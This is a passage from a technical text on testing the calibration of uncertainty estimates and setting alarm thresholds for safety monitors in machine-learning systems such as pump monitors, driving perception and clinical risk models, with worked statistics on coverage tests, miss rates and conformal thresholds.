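Valentin describes the one-sided folded test as effectively blind to bias, and argues that this is right for safety because only the width of the intervals matters. But a biased interval also misses more outcomes. If a normal forecast has the correct standard deviation but its mean is wrong by b standard deviations, the coverage of its 95% intervals is

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b),

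where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The results for several values of b are as follows.

| Error in the mean | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Largest shortfall at any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% | 0 points |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 48% | 94% | 2 points |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 45% | 92% | 6 points |
| 1 standard deviation | 33% | 83% | 21 points |

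With 365 forecasts and no tolerance, the test will usually miss a bias of 0.3 standard deviations and almost always detect a bias of one. So the claim holds only for small bias, and how small depends on the sample size.

Even a small bias can matter if the danger is on one side. Suppose a robot driving beside a cliff overestimates its distance from the edge by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The overall coverage of its 95% intervals falls by only one percentage point, but the chance that the robot is closer to the edge than the interval's lower limit almost doubles, from 2.5% to 4.8%. A one-sided test of that limit would be more relevant than a test of overall coverage.

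An older test is even less suitable for detecting bias. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) allows the variance of the unfolded PIT values to exceed 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution, by at most 10%. Intervals that are too narrow push PIT values towards 0 and 1, which raises the variance. For normal forecasts, the margin allows errors about 9% larger than stated, so that 95% intervals cover only 93% of outcomes. But bias pushes the values towards one end, which lowers the variance. If the mean is wrong by one standard deviation, the variance is about 0.056, below 1/12 (0.083), so the model passes even though its 95% intervals miss 17% of outcomes. The thesis combines this test with a coverage check, which can catch such errors.

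### Making the model prove its case

In all of these tests, a model passes unless the data provide strong evidence against it, and small samples often don't. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, and someone tests it on ten readings. The one-sided test rejects the model only if at least three readings fall outside their intervals, so the model passes 68% of the time.

This also happens with real models. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), a test based on calibration bands detected two overfitted models on only one of the train-test splits. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to collect less data.

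The alternative is to assume that the model is miscalibrated until the data show otherwise. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, apply this to human experts who give intervals for unknown quantities. They regard approving a poorly calibrated expert as a worse error than failing to recognise a good one. Their test starts from the hypothesis that

true coverage ≤ λ − ε or true coverage ≥ λ + ε,

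and approves the expert only if the data reject both parts. They set ε at five percentage points. For a safety check that accepts wide intervals, only the first part is needed.

The usual method in that field is to check whether an expert's hit rate exactly equals the stated level, but this makes it harder for a good expert to pass as the number of questions grows. A perfectly calibrated expert with 80% intervals has a 30% chance of getting exactly eight hits out of ten, but only a 10% chance of getting exactly 80 out of 100. Sometimes an exact match is impossible. In one exercise, 58 experts each answered 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, so matching the 80% level would have required 10.4 hits.

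The reversed test doesn't have this flaw, but it needs many more questions than most experts would agree to answer. Using two one-sided tests at the 5% level, an expert whose true coverage is exactly 80% would pass a 250-question test only about one time in five. Raising that to four in five would take about 550 questions.

Valentin calls the tolerance rule a one-sided equivalence test, the statistical name for a test of this reversed kind. But the tolerance rule still gives the benefit of the doubt to the model. The difference is in the sign of the allowance for chance:

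tolerance test: observed coverage ≥ λ − ε − allowance for chance;

reversed test: observed coverage ≥ λ − ε + allowance for chance.

The table compares the two for 95% intervals, with a tolerance of two points and a 5% error rate. It uses exact or nearly exact binomial limits for the 95% level only.

| Forecasts | Coverage needed, tolerance test | Chance that a model with 90% coverage passes it | Coverage needed, reversed test | Chance that a perfect model passes it |
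|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 70% | 98% | 12% |
| 365 | 91% | 37% | 95% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 0.1% | 94% | 98% |

The blood pressure model, with 89 of 100 readings inside its intervals, just passes the tolerance test and clearly fails the reversed one. Neither result is strong evidence with so few readings, because the first test passes most models that miss twice as often as stated, and the second fails most perfect ones. With 2,000 forecasts, the two tests give almost the same results. The reversed test gives the developer a reason to collect more data, because more data makes a good model more likely to pass. It therefore seems better for a safety decision, if the developer can collect enough data.

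Leaving out the allowance for chance doesn't solve the problem, because a check without one can still fail a perfect model or pass an overconfident one. The coverage check in Valentin's thesis requires only that observed coverage be at least 90% of the stated level. In the thesis's simulations, a perfect model failed this check 64% of the time with 100 forecasts, 31% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000. At the 95% level, the check accepts coverage as low as 85.5%, so the miss rate can be 14.5%, almost three times the stated 5%.

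### The two kinds of test on a million births

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues compared the two approaches on real data in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022). They fitted three models to American birth records from 2017 to predict whether a baby would weigh less than 2,500 grams, and kept one million births for testing. A classical test, which groups the forecasts into bins, rejected all three models with p-values of practically zero, so it gave no reason to prefer one over another.

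They then calculated a band that contains the true frequency at every forecast value at once, with 95% confidence. Their only assumption about the true frequency was that it never falls as the forecast rises. The true frequency at a forecast of 5%, for example, is therefore at most the average frequency over any range of higher forecasts and at least the average over any range of lower ones. They combined the binomial limits from all such ranges to get the band.

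According to the band, the true frequency was between 4.6% and 6.7% when the first model forecast 5%. A hospital could accept the model at that forecast if it can tolerate an error of two percentage points, but not if it can tolerate only one. The band also showed that the third model was miscalibrated below 10%, the range that probably matters most for medical decisions. A model can be approved as a whole only if the entire band lies within the tolerance. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the reversed test to predicted averages of other quantities.

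These bands need at least about 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow. In simulations where the assumption held, they contained the true frequencies more than 99.8% of the time, although only 95% was required. They are therefore wider than necessary, which makes it harder to show that a good model is calibrated well enough.

A report can also give the smallest tolerance that the data support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a question about language models. It had more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a negligible effect would have been statistically significant. For the blood pressure model, 89 hits in 100 are compatible with true coverage as low as about 82%, so the smallest tolerance is about 13 points. Reporting that number is more informative than reporting only a pass or a fail.

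### Widening the intervals until they pass

If a model fails the one-sided test, Valentin suggests increasing all of its stated variances until it passes. This makes planners more cautious but the forecasts less useful. If the blood pressure model's true coverage is 89% and its errors are normal, its intervals need to be about 23% wider to reach 95%.

Widening the intervals can compensate for bias, but correcting the mean would restore coverage without making them wider. If the mean is wrong by one standard deviation, the 95% intervals must be 35% wider to reach their stated coverage, and intervals at all levels must be 65% wider for every level to reach it. Using a single factor for all patients can also widen some intervals unnecessarily. In the earlier example, the stated standard deviation of 6 mmHg was too small and that of 12 mmHg was too large. Multiplying both by 1.24 would correct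 the first but make the second about 59% too large. Separate factors for the two groups of patients would avoid this, if each group has enough data to estimate one.

Valentin also argues that widening always errs in the safe direction, but it does so only if people take the safe action when they are uncertain. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug only if a patient's whole 95% interval is above 140 mmHg. A forecast of 152 with a standard deviation of 5 gives an interval from 142 to 162, so the patient gets the drug. After widening by 23%, the interval starts just below 140 and the patient goes untreated. Similarly, if a monitor shuts down a pump only when a fault is nearly certain, widening the intervals could leave a faulty pump running.

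Whoever widens the intervals should test them on cases not used to choose the factor. A one-sided test never rejects intervals for being too wide, so a model can always pass by issuing wide enough ones. A hospital could prevent this by setting a minimum coverage and a maximum average width before the test.

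## When a safety mechanism only needs a threshold

Testing whether the pump monitor's limit of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a fault would not change when the pump stops. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) suggest that for such a mechanism it may be better to measure how many faults the mechanism finds than to ask what the number means. Both worked on automated driving, and their argument starts from how safety engineers divide up a problem.

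### From a list of faults to a yes-or-no alarm

Safety engineers begin with the whole car, because whether a neural network is safe depends on the system it is part of. They list the hazards, set safety goals and use those goals to set requirements for each component. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, grades how rigorously they must meet each goal, from A (lowest) to D (highest). If they can't make a component's failures rare enough at the design stage, they add a safety mechanism that works while the car is running. The mechanism can stop faults from causing harm, though it doesn't make them rarer.

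To design a safety mechanism against a failure, engineers list the types of fault that could lead to it, which Aravantinos and Schlicht call fault models. The engineers then need a way to detect each type and a way to react when it is detected.

The paper's example is a neural network that takes camera and lidar (laser ranging) data and draws a three-dimensional box around each object. Each box has a position, size, heading and class (pedestrian, bicycle or car). Machine-learning papers usually count overlooked objects, phantom objects, wrong classes and errors in the box. Aravantinos and Schlicht find these categories too coarse for safety. Overlooking a pedestrian and overlooking a bicycle should be separate faults, as should mistaking a car for a pedestrian and mistaking a pedestrian for a car. Errors in heading need tolerances, such as 5° and 10°, perhaps with different integrity grades.

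Once the list exists, each fault is either present or absent, and the score is only a tool for deciding which. A heading 7° off is a fault under the 5° tolerance but acceptable under the 10° one. Aravantinos and Schlicht conclude that a continuous uncertainty is not relevant from a safety perspective because "faults are boolean, either we have a fault or we do not".

The engineers must then find out what share of faults the mechanism detects, which ISO 26262 calls its diagnostic coverage. If the coverage is too low for the integrity grade, they need further measures. The reaction to a detected fault, such as braking or letting a voter choose between contradictory components, is a separate design task.

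Diagnostic coverage is a concept from hardware engineering. Hardware fails at random, so engineers can run a component for a long time and count the failures. Ordinary software fails systematically, with the same input producing the same fault every time, so engineers should fix the fault. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks resemble hardware in one respect, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image can change the output unpredictably. A detection rate therefore makes sense for neural networks too, but it is measured over inputs and depends on which ones engineers test.

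The paper ends with open challenges, and the first is how to check that an uncertainty value is realistic. Suppose two classifiers recognise the same pedestrian but report different uncertainties. Which one should an engineer trust? Aravantinos and Schlicht consider several ways to find out:

- Existing methods for assessing realism are very hard to apply, they say, because there is no ground truth.
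- A statistician would repeat the experiment, but rerunning a network on the same input gives the same output. Sampling from several networks gives no guarantee either, because the networks themselves produce all the samples.
- People could label the uncertainty, for instance by drawing margins around the edges of a box, but this would not cover what the network has failed to learn.
- Engineers could set thresholds for the listed faults and count how many faults a test set reveals.

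They consider the last option the most promising. If the only purpose is to detect faults, they write, the best way "might not be trying to validate the uncertainty itself" but measuring how often it detects a fault. This would be much simpler, meet the needs of safety engineering, and avoid the question of what a given number means in reality.

This proposal is conditional, and the paper doesn't test it experimentally. The paper also overstates the difficulty of checking calibration. Nobody can observe the true uncertainty for one image, but an analyst can still compare stated probabilities with outcomes over many images. A better reason to skip that comparison is that the mechanism doesn't rely on the probabilities matching the outcomes.

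### Why rescaling the score changes nothing

The supporting proof is short. Let s be the score, t the threshold and g any strictly increasing function. Then

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t).

If the pump monitor's software squares every score and the engineer moves the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64, the pump stops in exactly the same cases as before, so the misses and false alarms don't change. The same is true of a recalibration that maps 0.8 to a more accurate 0.6 and keeps all the scores in the same order, provided the engineer moves the threshold to 0.6. If the engineer has already chosen the best threshold using labelled cases, such a recalibration cannot improve decisions about when to stop the pump.

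Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, use the same fact to simplify the choice of a score. A monitor based on the variance of a network's predictions performs exactly like one based on their standard deviation. The threshold must change with the score, however. If a software update rescales the score so that 0.8 becomes 0.6 and nobody lowers the threshold, the pump will keep running through faults that used to stop it.

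A worked example from ICLR Blogposts shows that a perfectly calibrated confidence score can be useless for detecting errors. An image classifier is right half the time, and a system discards its answer if the confidence is below a threshold. If the confidence is 0.5 for every image, it is perfectly calibrated, but the system can only keep every answer or discard every answer.

Another score is 0.9 for half of the images, on which the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 for the other half, on which it is right 20% of the time. Both values are too high, the second by 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.8, the system keeps only the first half, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The classifier gets 50 of every 100 images wrong, and the system discards 40 of those errors along with ten correct answers. Its miss rate and false alarm rate are both 20%. A calibrated score, with 0.8 and 0.2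 in place of 0.9 and 0.7, would produce the same result at a threshold of 0.5.

The labelled images are essential. Without them, someone who wanted 80% accuracy and took the scores at face value would keep everything, because 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, and would get 50%.

A better order of the cases does help. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct answers before any of its errors. If the ideal classifier is right on 80% of cases, it can answer those 80% without a mistake. Recalibration that preserves the order brings a real classifier no closer to this ideal, so they recommend methods that can reorder the cases, such as combining several models.

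They also note that earlier studies disagree about temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a network's raw scores by a constant. Some found that it made error filtering worse, and others found that it helped. One possible reason is that with more than two classes, temperature scaling doesn't always preserve the order of the confidences. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. For one image, the top class's raw score is 0.5 ahead of a single rival's, with the rest far behind, which gives a confidence of 62%. For another image, the top score is 3 ahead of each of the nine others, which gives 69%. Halving the raw scores lowers these confidences to 56% and 33%, so the second image is now less certain than the first. The proof doesn't cover such a change, and an engineer would have to choose the threshold again.

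Recalibration can also give the same value to cases that had different scores, as the CORP method did with the rain forecasts for Niamey. If a monitor uses the recalibrated value, no threshold can separate those cases.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Diagnostic coverage alone isn't enough to accept a monitor, because a monitor that always sounds the alarm detects every fault. Engineers also need the false alarm rate, and both rates have to apply to the threshold the monitor will use.

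*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes a wrapper that withholds a classifier's output when an error seems likely, since the rest of the system can handle a missing output more easily than a wrong one. The paper reports the remaining errors and the wrongly withheld outputs as shares of all cases. The share of remaining errors can be small even if the wrapper misses many of the classifier's errors. For example, if a classifier is wrong in 5% of cases and the wrapper reduces this to 1%, the wrapper has missed one error in five.

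A miss rate from a test also needs a confidence limit. If the true miss rate is p and the faults are independent, the chance of catching all n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299. So a monitor must catch 299 faults out of 299 to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%. If it misses any, the test needs more faults.

| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, none missed | One missed | Two missed |
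|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) points out that catching all 30 of 30 dangerous situations doesn't prove a miss rate below 5%. A monitor that misses 5% would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time, and the result is compatible with a miss rate as high as 9.5%.

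Good monitors can fail these tests too. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 faults only about 22% of the time. An engineer who expects a monitor to be only slightly better than required should plan to test many more faults than the minimum. The engineer should choose the number before testing begins, because adding faults until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence limit.

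These numbers apply to each type of fault separately. Suppose the object detector overlooks 280 cars and 19 pedestrians in a test, and the monitor raises an alarm every time. This shows that the monitor's miss rate is below 1% for this mixture of faults, but for pedestrians it only rules out rates above about 15%. If there are ten types of fault and all ten claims must hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from 299 to 528 faults of each type.

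The same fault can also have different causes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the conditions that cause perception systems to fail, such as a noisy sensor, fog, a dog when the network has no class for dogs, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training data showed only summer clothes. An attacker may also paint lines on the road to deceive the system, and general-purpose monitors are likely to miss such attacks. A monitor may work well against some of these threats and badly against others, so Ferreira and colleagues want monitors tested against every threat that the safety analysis identifies.

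An object detector usually attaches its uncertainty to the boxes it draws, but a pedestrian it misses may have no box. In that case, no threshold on the box scores can catch the fault, however well they are calibrated. Engineers need a score that exists for every image or region, or a different sensor.

Fault-free cases are usually plentiful, so the false alarm rate is easier to measure, but a rate per step differs from a rate per output. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that score a language model's output step by step and raise an alarm as soon as one score falls below a limit. It counts a false alarm if any step of a safe output triggers the alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step and 50 independent steps, about 40% of safe outputs would trigger an alarm.

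The data used to choose a threshold can't also give an unbiased test of it. An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one will tend to pick one that did well on those cases partly by chance. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, a threshold chosen on validation data for a 5% false alarm rate gave false alarm rates of 7.25% and 7.04% on new data from two robot-control models. Chance in choosing the threshold may not explain the difference, but finding it required separate data.

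### Thresholds with a guaranteed average miss rate

Conformal methods set the threshold from labelled faults in a way that limits the miss rate in advance. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, gives a simple version. Sort the scores of n labelled faults from lowest to highest, and choose the largest acceptable miss rate α. Then calculate

k = α(n + 1), rounded down,

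and raise an alarm for every score at or above the k-th lowest. With 199 labelled faults and α = 5%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest fault score.

This works because a new fault of the same kind as the 199 is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked. The monitor misses it only if it scores below the old tenth-lowest, which puts it in one of the lowest ten places. The chance of that is at most 10 in 200, or 5%, whatever the scores mean and however they are distributed.

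Sandireddy applied the rule to two publicly available detectors, counting any image with fire or smoke as a fault. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 for both, one detector missed 17.3% of these images and the other missed 8.4%. For a target miss rate of 5%, the rule gave typical thresholds of 0.28 and 0.42. Over 200 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves, the average miss rates were 4.8% and 4.9%.

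The rule must use only fault cases. A guarantee about all cases together would be of little use if only 1% of them are faults, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. For this reason, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, recommend separate guarantees for each class. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does the opposite of Sandireddy and sets a robot monitor's threshold from successful runs only, which limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about misses.

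The guarantee holds on average over the sets of labelled faults an engineer might have collected. For any one set of 199, the threshold may be too high or too low. If the scores have no ties, the monitor's true miss rate will be between about 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of such sets, and it will exceed 5% in 46% of them. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that this particular monitor misses less than 5% of faults should use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. The lower threshold tends to cause more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues compare both kinds of guarantee and suggest the stricter one if a single violation would be serious and there are enough labelled cases.

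The average guarantee needs only 19 faults to set a non-trivial threshold for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%, compared with 59 and 299 in the table. Luo and colleagues describe the saving as much larger because they compare their method with a general-purpose bound that needs nearly 15,000 faults to confirm a 1% miss rate. The exact calculation in the table is a fairer comparison.

They also discuss who can rely on an average. A driver who will face at most one dangerous situation cares about the chance of a missed warning in that situation, which is what the conformal guarantee covers. A company with a large fleet has more to worry about because failures may be correlated. If all its cars share one threshold, an unlucky set of labelled faults affects them all.

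The guarantee holds even if the score is useless. If a pump monitor's score has nothing to do with faults, a threshold that catches 95% of faults will also raise an alarm in about 95% of fault-free cases. A poor score therefore raises the false alarm rate, which the method doesn't control. Stricter limits cause more false alarms even with good detectors. In Sandireddy's test, lowering the target from 5% to 1% raised the two false alarm rates from 2.3% to 9.2% and from 1.4% to 6.9%. Some of the fires had a score of zero because the detector had drawn no box.

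### Whether future faults resemble the labelled ones

Everything in the last two subsections depends on future faults resembling the labelled ones. More precisely, the conformal proof requires exchangeability, meaning that a new fault and the labelled ones were equally likely to come in any order. A change in the mix of faults is enough to break this. With the threshold set for a 5% miss rate, one of Sandireddy's detectors missed only 0.4% of images with both fire and smoke, but 8.2% of those with smoke alone. It still met the overall target because the easier images made up for the harder ones. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, and if every future fire started as smoke alone, the detector would miss 8.2% of them. A separate threshold for each type would fix this, if there are enough labelled examples of each.

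Successive readings from one machine also violate the assumption. If all 199 labelled faults are consecutive readings from one broken bearing, they are closer to one fault than to 199. Luo and colleagues reduce the problem by taking each labelled example from a different driving scene. Situations within a new scene can then depend on one another, as long as each one on its own is exchangeable with the labelled examples.

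Weiss and Tonella doubt that the assumption can hold for neural networks. They argue that developers may know of no faults when they set the threshold, and that any faults they do know of cannot be assumed to represent everything that will go wrong in use. They therefore choose the threshold from false alarms alone. This is reasonable if there are no credible examples of faults, but the diagnostic coverage is then unknown, and an engineer who has to meet an integrity grade would have no evidence to offer.

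Their objection is serious, but it also applies to testing what the score means, because a calibration check uses past outcomes too. If faults become rarer but otherwise look the same, the miss rate and false alarm rate don't change, but a calibrated probability becomes wrong, as the smartwatch's 90% did outside the heart clinic.

Aravantinos and Schlicht's proposal therefore works for a mechanism like the pump monitor. The engineer can accept the monitor without knowing what 0.8 means if separate test data show acceptable miss and false alarm rates at that limit for every listed fault. This requires enough labelled faults, future faults that resemble them, and a retest of the limit whenever the score changes. The tests don't cover faults missing from the list. The proposal also doesn't apply if anyone uses the score for another purpose, such as multiplying each pump's score by the cost of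 a breakdown to decide which of two pumps to repair first.

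## When the threshold still depends on what the number means

An engineer can tune a pump monitor's limit by counting misses and false alarms, but this requires labelled faults, and a new type of pump may not have any yet. The engineer may still know roughly what a miss and a false alarm cost. Those costs are enough to set a limit, provided the monitor's score is a probability that matches how often faults occur.

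### Limits derived from costs

Suppose a missed fault costs C_FN (for "false negative") and a false alarm costs C_FP (for "false positive"). If a pump has a probability p of being faulty, doing nothing costs p × C_FN on average, and an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of a fault exceeds 1%. Suppose the model gives a group of pumps a probability of 0.5%, but 2% of them are faulty. The monitor raises no alarm, at an average cost of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 per pump. Raising the alarm for every pump would have cost 0.98 per pump, so an error of 1.5 percentage points about doubles the cost.

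A much larger error can be harmless. If the model gives 5% to pumps of which 20% are faulty, the monitor raises the alarm, which is the right decision at either figure. An error matters only if the stated probability p and the true frequency q lie on opposite sides of the limit t. The extra cost per case is then

|q − t| × (C_FP + C_FN),

which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 in the first example.

With labelled faults, the engineer would have noticed the problem and lowered the limit on this score, but some decisions have no single limit to lower. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that loses 75% of the credit line if a customer defaults, and loses the profit if it turns away a customer who would have paid. If the line is 10,000 and the profit 500, the lender should refuse when the risk of default exceeds 500 / (500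 + 7,500), or about 6%. If the profit is 1,500, the limit is about 17%. (This ignores what the lender could earn by lending the money to someone else.) Because the limit varies between customers, checking the probabilities over the whole range of limits is simpler than tuning each one.

### Errors close to the limit

Doctors often set limits in a similar way. A doctor who would accept up to 19 needless treatments in order to treat one patient who needs it has a limit of 5%. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain how such an exchange rate puts benefits and harms on the same scale. For a limit t, the net benefit of a model is

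(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated different kinds of miscalibration and showed that miscalibration reduces net benefit.

How much miscalibration matters depends on the limit. The hospital model from earlier gave 40 patients a 90% chance of returning, and 28 of them (70%) returned. Suppose the hospital arranges a home visit for everyone above a limit of 20%. These 40 patients should get a visit at either figure, and the same is true of every other group above the limit, so the miscalibration does no harm. If a needless visit costs four times as much as a missed return, the limit is 80%, and only these 40 patients get a visit. The hospital would then do better without the model, because the 12 needless visits cost as much as 48 missed returns, whereas visiting nobody would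 have meant only 28 missed returns.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* shows that, if the true risk rises with the score, recalibration cannot improve a model's net benefit at a limit exactly when the model is already calibrated at that limit. Errors at other risks don't matter as long as they leave patients on the correct side of the limit. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise finds that net benefit is most sensitive to errors in risks near the limit. It also finds that poor calibration within particular patient groups lowered its models' net benefit but hardly changed the differences between models with similar errors. A comparison of two models can therefore look sound even when the benefit of both is overstated.

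A calibration check should therefore focus on predictions near the limit, even though there may be few cases there. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* describes an alarm for psychiatric patients who may soon need emergency care. The limit was a probability of roughly 8%, which corresponds to counting the harm of a false alarm as about one-eleventh of the benefit of a correct one. Observed rates followed the predictions between 0 and 3%, but the overall statistics suggested some overconfidence at higher probabilities. The model would raise no alarm in the range where agreement was good, so that agreement provides little evidence about whether the limit is in the right place.

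### What an alarm means to the person who hears it

A monitor that shuts down the pump by itself needs no interpretation. If it alerts an operator instead, the operator has to decide what to do, and will want to know how likely it is that the pump is really faulty. With a miss rate m, a false alarm rate f and a share π of pumps that are faulty, the answer is

P(fault | alarm) = (1 − m)π / ((1 − m)π + f(1 − π)).

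The table shows what happens to 100,000 pumps if the monitor misses 5% of faults and raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy pumps.

| Share of pumps that are faulty | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Only the share of real cases has changed, as with the smartwatch outside the heart clinic. An operator who learned to trust the monitor at a site where 10% of pumps were faulty would be badly misled at a site where only 0.1% are.

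Alarms can be useful even when few of them are correct. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the operator should act on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being right, so the alarms in the third row are still worth acting on, but those in the last row are not. Without a monitor, the ten faults in the last row would cost as much as 990 false alarms. With the monitor, the average cost rises to about 2,050, nearly all of it from false alarms. The monitor breaks even when about one pump in 4,700 is faulty. So even if the operator knows the miss and false alarm rates exactly, deciding whether to use the monitor requires an estimate of how common faults are.

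If only the share of faulty pumps changes, and faulty and healthy pumps otherwise look the same, a calibrated probability can be corrected by multiplying its odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a fault in use / odds of a fault in the test data).

Suppose half of the pumps in the test data were faulty, and a score of 80% was calibrated there, so the odds that a pump with that score was faulty were 4 to 1. If 1% of the pumps in use are faulty, the odds at the same score become 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

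Developers often cause this problem by adding extra copies of rare cases to the training data. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the coronary arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels. After this kind of oversampling, the model's probabilities added up to more than 18 times the number of children who developed the swellings. Shifting the logarithm of the odds by the same amount for every child corrected the total and lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022.

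The correction shifted the probabilities without changing the order of the children, so a limit tuned on labelled cases would have worked equally well before and after it. A doctor using a cost-based limit of 5% would have treated many children needlessly before the correction. The corrected probabilities are still uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases ran from 0.5 to 2.

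### Scores that other components use

The reaction to a fault may involve several components. Suppose a car's camera system reports a pedestrian with 90% confidence, its lidar reports an empty road with 85% confidence, and a voter follows the more confident of the two. If the camera system is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the voter has chosen the less reliable answer. The earlier proof that rescaling changes nothing doesn't apply here, because it assumes the limit is rescaled along with the score. If a software update squares the camera's confidence but not the lidar's, the 90% becomes 81% and the voter follows the lidar instead. Engineers could tune a voting rule for this pair on labelled cases, but they would have to retune it whenever they replaced either component.

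Fault trees also depend on what the numbers mean. A fault tree is a diagram used to calculate the probability that a whole system fails from the probabilities of individual causes. If two detectors each overlook 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both overlook the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. If the true rates are 2%, the result is 0.04%, so doubling both inputs quadruples the result. Checking each detector's calibration separately can't test whether their errors are independent. If both detectors fail in the same fog, they may overlook the same 1% of pedestrians, a hundred times the 0.01% calculated by assuming independence.

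### Uncertainty wrappers

One way to give other components a number they can use is an uncertainty wrapper, which treats the model as a black box and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe one for a pedestrian detector. Sensors or small models first measure conditions that affect the image, such as rain, a dirty lens or the distance to the pedestrian. A decision tree then assigns the current situation to a group of situations with similar error rates. A separate part uses information such as the car's GPS position to estimate whether the car is outside the conditions the system was designed for.

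The developers estimate each group's error rate on representative data that they did not use to build the tree. The wrapper gives an upper limit for that rate at a chosen confidence level. Suppose the detector is wrong in 2 of 100 cases in one group and 10 of 500 in another. The observed rate is 2% in both, but the exact 95% upper limits are 6.2% and 3.4%. A voter that compared these limits would favor the second group because the developers had more data on it. That may be reasonable for safety, but it doesn't mean the detector is more accurate there.

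A test of such a value should check whether the error rate is at or below it, since the value is meant to be cautious. The confidence level also applies to each group separately, so if a tree has 20 groups and uses 95% limits, about one group may have a true error rate above its limit. The limit describes the group's average, so the reference class problem remains for any single image.

The stated uncertainty can also jump at the boundary between two groups, for example between a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing these jumps on images from a driving simulator, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. All five made the estimates smoother, and random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising on the Brier score. But all five methods were harder to interpret and slower to run, and each improved some components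 of the Brier score while worsening others.

### What a planner does with the value

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) examines what the rest of the system should do with uncertainty values. Its example is a car that follows another and estimates how much grip the leading car has on the road. The safe gap is the distance the follower travels while reacting and braking, minus the leader's braking distance. At 90 km/h, if grip limits the braking, the leader's braking distance is about 80 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and 40 metres with 0.8. If the system estimates 0.4 and the true value is 0.8, the follower will be about 40 metres too close.

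One of their designs, the uncertainty supervisor, receives a friction estimate and the uncertainty that this estimate is too low. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest friction that could occur. Engineers could tune this threshold on labelled cases.

Another design, the safety margin selector, receives a whole distribution and picks a value that the true friction will exceed only with an acceptable probability. If the estimate is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the acceptable probability is 1%, the selector chooses 0.73. But if the true errors are one and a half times as large as stated, the friction will exceed 0.73 about 6% of the time, so achieving the intended safety level depends on whether the distribution's upper tail is right.

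Both designs have adaptive versions, in which the acceptable uncertainty depends on the situation. For example, the car can tolerate more uncertainty at low speed, where a collision is less severe. The uncertainty value must then be accurate at several levels instead of one. Groß and colleagues, citing ISO 26262, warn engineers not to divide driving into situations so narrow that each seems to need only a low integrity grade.

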